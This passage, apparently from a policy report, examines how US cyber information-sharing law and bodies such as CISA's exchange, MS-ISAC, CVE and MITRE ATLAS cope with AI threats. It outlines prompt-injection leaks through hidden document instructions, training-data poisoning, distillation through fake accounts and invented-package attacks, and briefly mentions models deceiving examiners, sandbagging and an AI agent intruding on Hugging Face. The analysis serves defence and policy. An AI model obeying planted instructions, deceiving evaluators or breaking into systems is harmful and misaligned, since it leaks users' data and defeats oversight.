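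A broader argument for coverage rests on the definition of a vulnerability as any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control. If a chatbot's refusal is a security control, then every weakness in it is a vulnerability, even if no one's system is harmed. A company's lawyers might accept that. But they would also notice that a consumer who tricks a chatbot may only have broken its terms of service, a kind of violation Congress expressly excluded, and that typing a request can be protected speech.

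Poisoning training data is a threat under the Act when an intruder breaks into a data store and changes its contents, because the definition includes damage to the integrity of information. The Act is harder to apply when an attacker posts misleading pages on a public website and waits for a developer to collect them, since the attacker was entitled to edit the website and the developer chose to copy it. This could still count as an unauthorized effort to corrupt the finished model, which is probably the better reading, but a lawyer could not guarantee it. Bad data that got in by accident is not a threat under the Act, although it might reveal a vulnerability in how the developer checks its sources.

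**Copying through outputs.** Anthropic reported bulk questioning of its model through accounts with fake identities, which look like a method of defeating a security control. But the fraudulent accounts received the answers that Anthropic sells to everyone, and its systems kept working normally. Anthropic would have to argue that the model's abilities are confidential information that leaks out one answer at a time. The exclusion for terms-of-service violations mentions only consumer terms, so it might not apply to business accounts, but an action that isn't excluded must still meet the main definition.

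The law's antitrust exemption doesn't cover exchanges of customer lists, and a list of suspicious accounts passed between competitors is a customer list until someone proves the suspicion. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by sharing payment patterns and network addresses instead of names.

**Unexpected conduct.** The law defines a threat as an action and does not require a human attacker. The details of the intrusion were therefore shareable when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as was the flaw that OpenAI's agent found in Artifactory. If a model deceives its examiners in a closed test, or deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do, other developers would want to know, but no one's system has been attacked. Unusual activity qualifies only if it appears to indicate a vulnerability or a threat. DHS and DOJ apply the same limit to industrial machinery. A company can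 share data about equipment that fails early if it suspects that someone exploited a vulnerability, but not merely because the failure is strange.

The Act offers the least protection for early warnings about a new model's dangerous capabilities, though these might give other organizations the most time to prepare. If a developer discovers that its next model can help design a pathogen, there is no information system to protect. If the model can instead find flaws in widely used software, each flaw it finds is an indicator, but a general warning that such a model is coming describes no particular threat or vulnerability. That warning also closely resembles information about future competitive plans, which the antitrust exemption leaves out.

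### Two lapses and a series of deadlines

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and its protections lapsed for six weeks. On November 12, Congress restored them through a temporary funding law that ran only to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). They lapsed again on that date and returned on February 3, when an annual spending law extended them to September 30. In early September, another temporary funding package moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

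On December 8, 2026, the Act was three days from expiring. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a bill that day to fund the government through March 19, which would also extend the Act again. The bill had not yet become law. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, also relies on the Act, so its contributors face the same deadline.

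The Congressional Research Service warned that exchanges of threat information between companies, and even the market for security services, might collapse if the Act's explicit permission lapsed. During the first lapse, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, expected other industries to share less. She was especially worried about suppliers such as Microsoft and Google, according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*.

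A year after the first expiry, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. He had noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but attributed that to cuts in staff and money. His impression of sharing comes from a group whose members must submit information every week, so they are among the companies least likely to stop. Nobody appears to have published figures for sharing before, during and after the lapses, so neither the fears nor Daniel's impression can be checked against data.

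It isn't surprising that a six-week lapse would change little for established programs. The financial center had been running for 16 years before the Act existed, the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement did not expire with it, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections. But a company deciding whether to start a new program has to ask its lawyers what the law will be next year, and most AI developers and their customers are closer to that position. If the lapses harmed the sharing of information on AI threats, they probably did so by keeping new arrangements from starting, and that effect would not show up in Daniel's experience or in most statistics.

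GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), published before the first lapse, concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. This finding supports keeping the Act, but it does not separate the effect of the legal protections from that of the channels the government built alongside them. The Congressional Research Service notes that DHS was already developing its automated system under other powers, so the system could outlast the Act.

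### The quarrel over renewal

Support for a long renewal is broad. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wants faster exchanges in both directions and sees the Act as one way to achieve them (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law*). In November 2026, a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups want a ten-year extension included in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

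The experts whom GAO consulted for its November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity also want a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which criticizes GAO for leaving out the two lapses. Several of the experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge for defenders who use AI. GAO lists better threat sharing among 16 policy options but does not recommend any of them, so its report adds expert support for renewal without endorsing a particular bill.

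The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He will support a long renewal only with an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech. Paul's example is sending the FBI to the headquarters of Twitter or Facebook to threaten them. He objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how social media companies moderated posts, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

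Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same initials. The amendment, as Paul describes it, would not change what companies may share about attacks or how the law protects them. Paul's concern has some connection to the Act, because the agency runs the channels through which companies report. But he wants to forbid pressure on companies over their users' speech, which the Act neither authorizes nor requires. Congress could pass his amendment as a separate law. The reason to attach it to the renewal is bargaining power, since so many people want the Act renewed.

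Privacy was the bigger objection before 2015. *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a "fierce debate" before the Act passed, and earlier attempts at a sharing law had met public suspicion of government surveillance. Critics worried about what companies would reveal about individuals and how officials would use it. Congress responded with the narrow definitions, the purpose requirement and the duty to remove personal information. Recent reviews by inspectors general found no personal information shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

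This is good evidence that companies and agencies follow the rules, but the rules are fairly lenient. A company has to remove only what it knows to be personal and unrelated to the threat, so it could share private details that nobody noticed without breaking the rules. That risk is small for server addresses and file fingerprints. It would be larger if AI developers began to share conversation logs, and the old privacy objection might then be stronger.

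The politics may change in January 2027. Matishak reports that Democrats will take control of the Senate and that Maggie Hassan is expected to replace Paul as chair. Hassan co-sponsors Peters's bill, which would extend the Act unchanged through fiscal year 2035.

### Renew it as it is, or add AI

Peters's original bill is a "clean extension", meaning that it changes only the expiry date. A second Peters bill would have applied the protections retroactively to the first lapse and renamed the law, which might reduce the confusion with the agency. In the House, the Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to renew the Act through 2035 with some changes. The full House had not voted on it by October 2026.

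The best argument for a clean extension is speed. Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which organizes rewards for people who find security flaws, argued before the first expiry that only a clean renewal could keep sharing uninterrupted, and that the secure development of AI depended on it. Every new definition gives somebody a reason to object, and the bill has already stalled over a dispute about social media. New definitions could also narrow the law. If Congress lists distillation but not poisoned data, a court might infer that Congress meant to exclude poisoned data, which the present general wording may well cover.

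The opposing argument is that companies' lawyers rely on protections that are clear. The Congressional Research Service describes observers who consider broader definitions vital because companies need to know which information they can safely share. Congress could name new kinds of attack, or use more general language that covers technologies nobody has thought of yet. Cautious lawyers at a frontier developer might treat "doubtful" in the table of cases as "no", in which case the company would share less information than the Act protects.

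Daniel would do both, first renewing the Act in its current form for a medium term, then using that time to write better definitions. This is sensible if Congress returns to the subject, which short extensions have not yet led it to do. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a product security company, called such extensions counterproductive for a country that has chosen to rely on voluntary sharing (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

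The law would need more rewriting for some AI cases than for others. Adding a few words about distillation and corrupted training data would settle two of the doubtful cases. Covering reports of deceptive models or dangerous biological capabilities would require a larger change, because these reports meet neither the purpose requirement nor the definition of an indicator. Congress would have to protect sharing that aims to prevent AI systems from harming people, not only sharing that aims to prevent harm to information systems. An antitrust exemption for that purpose would be much harder to police, because competitors allowed to discuss which capabilities are too dangerous to release could easily move on to discussing when to release their products.

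Congress can also choose whether sharing should stay voluntary. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of requiring it from organizations that see many attacks, such as cloud providers and security firms. Congress made a similar decision in 2022 to require incident reports from critical infrastructure operators. Mandatory sharing would address the incentive to withhold information, which changing the law's definitions cannot do.

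Official guidance could remove some of the doubt in the meantime. DHS and DOJ have already published nine examples of information that companies may share about industrial control systems, the computers that run pipelines and power plants. They could do the same for hidden instructions, poisoned data and stolen model accounts without a vote in Congress. The new examples would not bind courts and could not extend the Act to a warning about a pathogen, but hesitant lawyers could cite them for as long as the Act remains in force.

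## How well the existing bodies have worked, 2016 to 2026

The 2015 Act lets companies share information, but somebody still has to receive, check and distribute it. Since 2016, the main federal channel has been Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that CISA runs. Its record is unusually well documented because Congress ordered inspectors general to review sharing under the Act every two years.

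### The automated exchange

A participant's software submits a record in the STIX format. CISA's software checks it for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human analyst. It then adds the record to one or more of three collections, which other participants download through TAXII. One collection is for federal agencies, another is for all participants, and the third, which is small, is for outside organizations that have signed an additional agreement.

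| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

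These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. They include only direct connections, but ISACs and commercial security products pass the data on, so the exchange reaches more organizations than the table shows.

Two organizations account for most of the swings in the last column. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million records stopped sharing in 2022. It had unspecified security concerns about transferring data from its own system, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 percent of that year's public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

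The recovery in 2024 is also smaller than it looks. The total adds the three collections together, and the new platform put more than 4 million records into each of the two large ones. Most of these records were probably counted twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would be about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants on poor outreach. CISA stopped promoting the exchange in May 2022 without explaining why, and one major organization learned of the exchange only through its own research. But the number of participants had already halved in 2021, so the pause in promotion better explains why the number didn't recover than why it fell.

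### What a count of indicators cannot show

CISA reported that information sharing had grown by more than 162 percent between 2019 and 2020. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm this increase. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run a query, because a staff shortage had ended their reporting dashboard in 2018. Officials also said the system could not show how many of the records were distinct.

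A count also doesn't show how much information reached anyone. While the exchange's total rose almost tenfold from 2023 to 2024, the number of records the Justice Department received from it fell by a third, from about 184,000 to 123,000. That comparison comes from IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies. The Treasury's security operations center chose not to connect to the exchange. It said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers were active, although another Treasury office was satisfied with the information it received.

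The most persistent complaint was about the quality of the information shared. Participants told the 2022 auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some were false alarms, including harmless addresses that recipients would have blocked if they had trusted the indicators. In its review of 2017 and 2018, DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended better information, system upgrades and more staff. CISA completed an upgrade in March 2022 that added fields for context and a score showing whether other sources support an indicator. But in the 2025 joint report, the Commerce Department said that many records lacked enough information to show whether they were still relevant.

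The evidence in the exchange's favor is thin. The inspectors general concluded that federal sharing had improved over the two years, and the private participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the exchange useful. But the auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, none of them federal. They examined 17 unclassified records from each year to judge whether DHS shared information promptly.

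Counting records also rewards bulk data over more useful analysis. Connecting a commercial feed can add millions of addresses overnight, while a careful account of a new attack method adds only one record.

CISA also stopped sharing classified indicators with companies in 2024, after deciding that the results did not justify the technology and staff required. Companies don't need classified information to defend against most ordinary attacks. But warnings of a foreign plan to steal a model's weights might contain it, and the automated exchange accepts only unclassified material.

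### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 so that people who understand an attack could discuss it, which an automated feed doesn't allow. Security staff from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google exchange signs of suspicious activity with officials and with defenders of hospitals, schools and water systems. The collaborative also plans for future threats, coordinates the response to major incidents and publishes advice. CISA describes it as the government's focal point for cooperation across industries, so it avoids the main weakness of the ISACs, which is that each serves one industry even when many industries use the same AI assistant. In January 2025 the collaborative published a playbook for sharing information on AI incidents.

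In a report from early 2024, five outside professionals who participated in the JCDC told Politico that they and many colleagues had pulled back from it. Business of Tech's *JCDC's Setback* (2024) summarizes their reasons as mismanagement and fear of a conservative backlash against people who worked with CISA. CISA disputed the account. Five people cannot establish how many others had pulled back. A membership list would not show this either, because volunteers can reduce their efforts without resigning.

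The collaborative had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and maintain relations with more than 100 agencies. In July 2025 its main support contract expired while an extension awaited approval from the office of Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. People familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of contractors had fallen from more than 100 to ten. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but did not specify them.

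### The center for state and local governments

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves states, cities, school districts, public hospitals and police departments. It is part of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. For more than 20 years, federal money made membership free. DHS canceled the funding in 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging fees.

The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state, on the day its federal funding ended. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reported 5,618 members in mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70 percent, with only 21 states remaining. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which also removed nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it did not consider membership worth the money, so cost was not the only reason members left.

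The center's supply of data shrank much less. It still collected information from roughly 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, both down only slightly. John Gilligan, who heads the parent nonprofit, said the threat information was as good as before and that the center had increased its analysis, though he was trying to recruit members at the time. The data could still shrink, because the center had only just begun to remove thousands of localities that had neither canceled nor paid.

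If Gilligan is right, most of the members the center lost when it began charging fees had received warnings but contributed little, so the center kept much of its knowledge. But the fees also cut off many who needed that knowledge, including small towns with water systems to defend. Membership had been made free in order to protect such places.

Federal grant rules made matters worse by barring states and localities from spending their cybersecurity grants on the center. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that FEMA, the federal emergency agency, partly relaxed this rule in July 2026, letting recipients buy individual services but not memberships that bundle them. But the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that grants can pay for membership too. Senator Mark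 Warner has introduced a bill to restore the annual funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

AI has made the gap more pressing. In a May 2026 letter, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked DHS how it would tell state and local governments about flaws found by frontier models and get fixes to the people who run the affected systems (Senate Democrats, 2026). Schumer's party opposes the administration that cut the funding, but his questions still matter, because even a clearinghouse that finds and sorts every flaw in a town's software can't protect the town unless someone there hears about the fix and installs it.

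### The catalogs of software flaws

Nearly everyone uses the CVE program, but it almost lost its funding. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, operates the catalog with money from CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that funding would end and operations would stop the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Katie Noble, a board member, said the board had not known about a contract dispute.

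The scare led others to prepare alternatives. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) describes a new CVE Foundation, which wants several sources of funding, and a European database that opened a month after the scare and imports entries from CVE. Another system lets organizations create records independently. Backup catalogs reduce the danger of a sudden shutdown, but if they assign different numbers to the same flaw, defenders lose the common reference that makes CVE useful.

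By March 2026, AI tools were also producing reports faster than people could process them. Software projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, received about 5,200 private vulnerability reports in the first 24 days of that month, eight times the usual rate. Not all of these reports become CVE entries, but the CVE program has to number the ones that do. Madison Ficorilli, a security manager at GitHub, said that preparing CVE data took five to eight times longer than before because the information was so poor. Noble complained that the program had taken more than three years to build a new website.

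A second delay can occur at NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. In 2024 NIST acknowledged a growing backlog of entries awaiting this work. Until NIST adds this information, security software that relies on it may not identify which products have the flaw.

Bob Lord, another CVE board member, wants the program to reject incomplete records on submission rather than leave others to repair them later. That would help with ordinary software, where a complete record names a product and a version. The rule would be harder to apply to AI models, whose flaws may not belong to a fixed version.

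### A weaker agency and a missing meeting room

CISA has a part in all of these arrangements. It runs the exchange and the collaborative, pays for CVE, and serves as the main federal contact for nine of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that CISA was operating at less than half its capacity, and he blamed both the administration and Congress. He was speaking at a House hearing in April 2026, where Visner (2026) spoke for the space industry's ISAC. CISA's own assessment, cited in the testimony, put the vacancy rate in key mission areas at 40 percent. The president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $707 million.

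CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director during President Trump's second term. Its acting director in September 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, called reporting about the agency's future incomplete and said CISA would concentrate on critical infrastructure, local governments and threat sharing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025). A year later the acting director was Nick Andersen. Geller's *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (2026) reports that he wanted staff who could "pivot from day to day". Generalists suit a short-staffed agency, but they are less likely than specialists to recognize that an AI assistant's strange behavior was an attack.

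Companies also lost their usual way of meeting officials in confidence when DHS abruptly ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. CIPAC, created in 2006, brought together councils of companies and councils of agencies. Montgomery testified that after it ended, industry leaders canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cyber working group.

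The loss matters for AI because CIPAC covered discussions that the 2015 Act does not. FDD (2026), Montgomery's think tank, explains that the Act shields the sharing of threat indicators, while CIPAC protected conversations between several companies and the government. The Act does not cover a developer's general warning about its next model's abilities, which would fit naturally in a confidential meeting with utilities and officials.

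An industry coalition tried to fill part of the gap and promised not to duplicate the sharing centers. According to a CyberMaterial summary, former CISA official Brian Harrell warned that groups without federal oversight lack government intelligence and the antitrust immunity that companies previously relied on.

DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in a notice published on July 1, 2026. CISA manages it and appoints its members. It has councils for individual sectors, regions and industries, and cross-sector councils for emerging threats, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. A cross-sector council could discuss AI even if no one has designated it a critical sector. In February, Andersen had discussed the new system and the planned AI-ISAC at the same time, CyberScoop reported.

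The department exempted ANCHOR-CI from the federal law that opens advisory committees to the public. This keeps discussions private, which is different from protecting participants against lawsuits or antitrust claims. In February, FDD had reported that companies still didn't know whether they would get the protections CIPAC had given them. ANCHOR-CI is also an advisory body, so it can help people build trust and agree on plans, but a company with an urgent warning outside business hours needs a staffed watch center.

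### Using AI to do the sorting

AI could partly relieve the staff shortage. CISA officials told the 2025 auditors that participants in the automated exchange had more trouble finding indicators relevant to their industry than handling the volume. Language models can label and rank records cheaply.

Sharing centers have published little about using AI to sort alerts. IC OIG reports that the intelligence agencies' security coordination center redesigned its sharing system so that it could add AI and machine learning, but reports no results. MS-ISAC has automated more tasks since its staff cuts. Its clearest example is a self-guided introduction for new members, which saves time but does not analyze threats. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI, begun in September, to help state and local governments defend themselves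 with limited staff.

When sorting, a model can remove duplicates and guess which industry an address concerns, but it cannot supply context that the sender left out. Software might be more useful before a report is sent, when it could prompt the victim's security team for an explanation while the details are fresh and turn the answers into a usable report.

### Too weak, or too easily drained

One conclusion from this record is that the existing bodies are too weak to take on AI. The automated exchange was losing participants and sending out indicators without context well before the 2025 cuts, so restoring budgets would not be enough to fix it. Handling AI threats would also require expertise that CISA has trouble hiring. A frontier developer could reasonably hesitate to trust an embarrassing report to an agency with an acting director and many empty posts.

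The opposite conclusion is that a new body would take staff, time and money from the existing ones. It would need analysts who understand both attacks and AI models, and every existing body wants the same people. Companies would have more meetings to attend, CISA would have another partner to support, and counties that cannot afford one sharing center would not pay for a second.

The space industry's ISAC began in 2019 and now has more than 120 members. Visner, who chairs its board, told Congress that members provide most of its money. It has also joined the national council through which the ISACs cooperate. So an industry can build a new center without relying mainly on federal funds or cutting itself off from other industries' centers, although this one did not open a watch center until 2023. Frontier AI developers could afford something similar.

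Such a center would also be safer from the decisions that did much of the recent damage. DHS canceled MS-ISAC's funding, let the collaborative's contract lapse and closed CIPAC, while CVE came within a day of losing its federal funding. Even a well-designed new body would face the same risks if it depended on DHS for its budget or its meetings.

The worry about draining resources is more convincing for delivering warnings. Developers could pay for a center that understands attacks on their models, but they have no existing relationships with thousands of school districts and water systems. MS-ISAC had such relationships until 2025, when its parent nonprofit was spending about $1 million a month to support it. Building another network of that size and persuading local officials to trust it would cost far more.

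## Fitting AI into existing frameworks, 2018 to 2026

Adding AI to the catalogs, data formats and procedures that security teams already use costs less than building another center. Researchers raised this possibility before most companies had AI systems that attackers would want to target. In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results and recommended borrowing from computer security. It asked what ISACs had achieved and whether parts of their model would be useful for AI, but left both questions to later research.

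Brundage and colleagues were thinking mainly of dangerous capabilities, such as a system that is good at automated hacking. A developer would reveal the details only to organizations that met certain conditions, such as agreeing to random inspections. FS-ISAC, by comparison, mainly requires its members to belong to the industry, pay a fee and respect the labels. Brundage and colleagues also asked what "patching" could mean for AI, and whether to presume every AI system vulnerable until it is proven secure. If so, privately warning a developer about one more flaw would achieve little.

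Several of these questions came up again at the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues described, which also included academics who study attacks on machine learning. Most participants supported the recommendations, which therefore reflect the judgment of an invited group that met four months before ChatGPT was released.

The group had few real attacks to learn from. In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database about a flaw in a machine learning model. It described a spam filter that attackers could copy and then learn to evade. MITRE, which operates the CVE catalog, also kept a collection of 15 case studies. Only one, the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, resembled a real attack of a type that researchers had studied.

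Participants wanted a trusted forum for incidents. They also debated what to do about flaws that nobody can patch. One participant favored more secrecy, because publishing such a flaw helps attackers. Another thought users should know about it so they could protect themselves. Måløy later published the Copilot attack for the same reason. The group did not agree on whether to change coordinated disclosure.

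Attacks have since occurred outside the laboratory, including the copying of Anthropic's model and the intrusion at Hugging Face. Several organizations have also built parts of what the workshop's participants wanted.

### A catalog of attacks and a place to report them

Many security teams use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' goals and methods. MITRE modeled a second catalog, ATLAS, on it to cover attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists each method under the goal it serves and also includes defenses and case studies.

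Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, publish malicious software under one of them, and wait for someone to follow the model's advice. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) announced separate ATLAS entries for discovering the invented names and for publishing something under them, so a bank and a hospital that encounter this attack can now describe it in the same words.

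The ATLAS catalog has grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a joint project with industry added more than 45 techniques and subtechniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has produced a first rapid report on an emerging incident. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter credit include banks, a hospital chain, security firms and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ATLAS therefore has good support among companies that use AI, but the list is missing some of the developers that know most about how models fail.

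In fall 2024, MITRE also opened something close to the trusted forum the workshop had found lacking. MITRE (2024) describes it as a way to quickly share information about attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them, building on two years of sharing among ATLAS contributors. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), an organization that submits an incident joins the group that can see anonymized data from others.

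This is the access rule from the example of the two firms, where a firm that withheld its finding received nothing, and it gives companies a reason to report. But if a company must submit an incident to get access, one that has not yet had an incident cannot get the warnings that might prevent it. Legal protection is also uneven, because the 2015 Act probably protects a company that reports an attack to MITRE, but not one that reports an accident with no attacker and no security flaw.

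Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to the CVE catalog and to ASIAS, MITRE's program for sharing aviation safety data. It is hard to tell whether the scheme has come close to either, because Cunningham and Dotter count new techniques, defenses and case studies but give no figure for incident reports. The omission matters because a busy forum would be strong evidence that existing institutions can adapt.

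MITRE based its incident reports on STIX and translated the ATLAS catalog into the same format, so software built for ordinary threat information can read both. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* proposes extra STIX fields that would follow Cisco's own list of 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques. Cisco has an interest in its list becoming the standard. In the report's comparison of competing frameworks, Cisco's list fully covers all seven dimensions, and no other framework fully covers more than one.

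Centers that share a format may still use different terms for the same attack method. If one uses MITRE's terms and another uses Cisco's, software can read both records but may not link them unless somebody maintains a translation between the two lists. The new fields would mainly help analysts, who could use a label such as "prompt injection" to find related reports and notice that a method is spreading.

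### Frameworks for managing risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide to how an organization should handle the risks of its AI systems. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The engineering firm could have used them like this:

- **Govern:** put someone in charge of the assistant and decide who may switch it off.
- **Map:** list what the assistant can read and where it can send data, and note that some of the documents come from outsiders.
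- **Measure:** plant harmless hidden instructions in test documents and count how often the assistant obeys.
- **Manage:** stop the assistant from loading images from unknown addresses, and write down what goes wrong.

A firm that did all this might never have leaked its contracts. The framework also recommends that organizations have practices for identifying incidents and sharing information, and that they tell the people involved or affected about incidents and errors. But it does not create an office to receive the reports. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which supplements the framework for systems such as chatbots, treats incident disclosure as one of its main concerns and states that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents.

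In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of another profile, which adds AI to its older Cybersecurity Framework. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. Building on the older framework is a sensible way to reach security teams, because many already organize their work around it. That framework also calls for organizations to receive threat information from sharing forums and to pass information to outsiders they have chosen. A bank can use the new profile to include AI in these exchanges, but it still needs a forum that covers AI threats.

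A risk framework such as NIST's only helps each firm manage its own risks, so firms that all follow it could still suffer the same leak one after another. Passing one firm's discovery to others takes an institution with staff who can receive a report, check it, remove the victim's name and send it to those who need it. Even then, the institution cannot make a firm change its settings, and a firm that has never listed its AI assistants may not realize that a warning concerns it.

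NIST could also produce information itself, instead of only advising others to share theirs. The workshop participants wanted the government to offer test beds and audits as well as write standards. Their example was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, an ongoing voluntary test that developers can use to look for biases in their systems. A similar test for hidden-instruction attacks would reveal weaknesses without relying on victims to report attacks.

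### CISA's playbook

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The playbook comes closer to what the engineering firm needed because it names a recipient. It is for companies that develop, provide or use AI, and it covers both incidents and vulnerabilities. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners helped shape it by working through possible incidents in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

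It lists the details to report and explains what CISA may do with them, such as passing on ways to detect an attack and notifying other organizations at risk. For the engineering firm, the main attraction is that CISA could warn the assistant's customers in every industry. The 2015 Act would also protect a report sent through an approved channel.

The firm does not have to report, though, and CISA describes what it may do with a report without committing to any action or deadline. Whether a report leads to a warning depends on staff at the collaborative, which reportedly lost most of its contractors six months after the playbook appeared. CISA had promised to keep the playbook up to date, but updates are of little use without analysts to read what firms submit.

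### A flaw without a version number

The CVE catalog is harder to extend to AI than a checklist is, because a shared number works well only if everyone can identify the flaw and the affected product.

Part of the engineering firm's problem fits easily into existing frameworks. The assistant loaded images from any web address, and its maker can reproduce that behavior, change it and publish a CVE entry, much as Microsoft did with Copilot. But the model inside the assistant also treated a line in a document as an instruction. Blocking the images doesn't fix that, and every other product built on the model may have the same weakness.

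Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that an AI model follows about three times in ten, whatever product the model is in, and requests a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the product's maker, decides whether the finding is a vulnerability and, if so, assigns the number and fills in the record.

The request for a CVE number will probably stop at the first decision, which is whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. Under CVE policy, as NVIDIA summarizes it, a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The model on its own only produces text and leaks nothing until somebody connects it to a firm's files, and its developer can argue that following instructions is what the model is for. Musser and colleagues noted that the CVE process generally lets product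 owners define vulnerabilities in their own systems, so the researcher may never get a number if the developer says no.

Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers, let people submit jobs without checking whether they had permission. Colter and colleagues report that security scans left this out because of a dispute over whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Attackers used it for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion in hijacked machines and computing time. Ray is ordinary software, so it at least had a clear owner, and a permission check was possible.

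If the model's developer agrees that the weakness is a vulnerability, someone must still decide whose vulnerability it is, since one company may own the original model and another the adapted copy in the assistant. The record should also identify the affected versions, but a company that hosts a model can change it without renaming the model, and nobody may know which adapted copies inherited the weakness.

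Testing is also less conclusive for AI systems than for ordinary software. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* notes that most security tools assume a system behaves the same way every time. If an attack wording works three times in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of never seeing it work. If retraining then cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, the tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it work once, while an attacker who sent a thousand documents containing it could expect about ten successes. It is unclear whether the developer should mark such a flaw as fixed.

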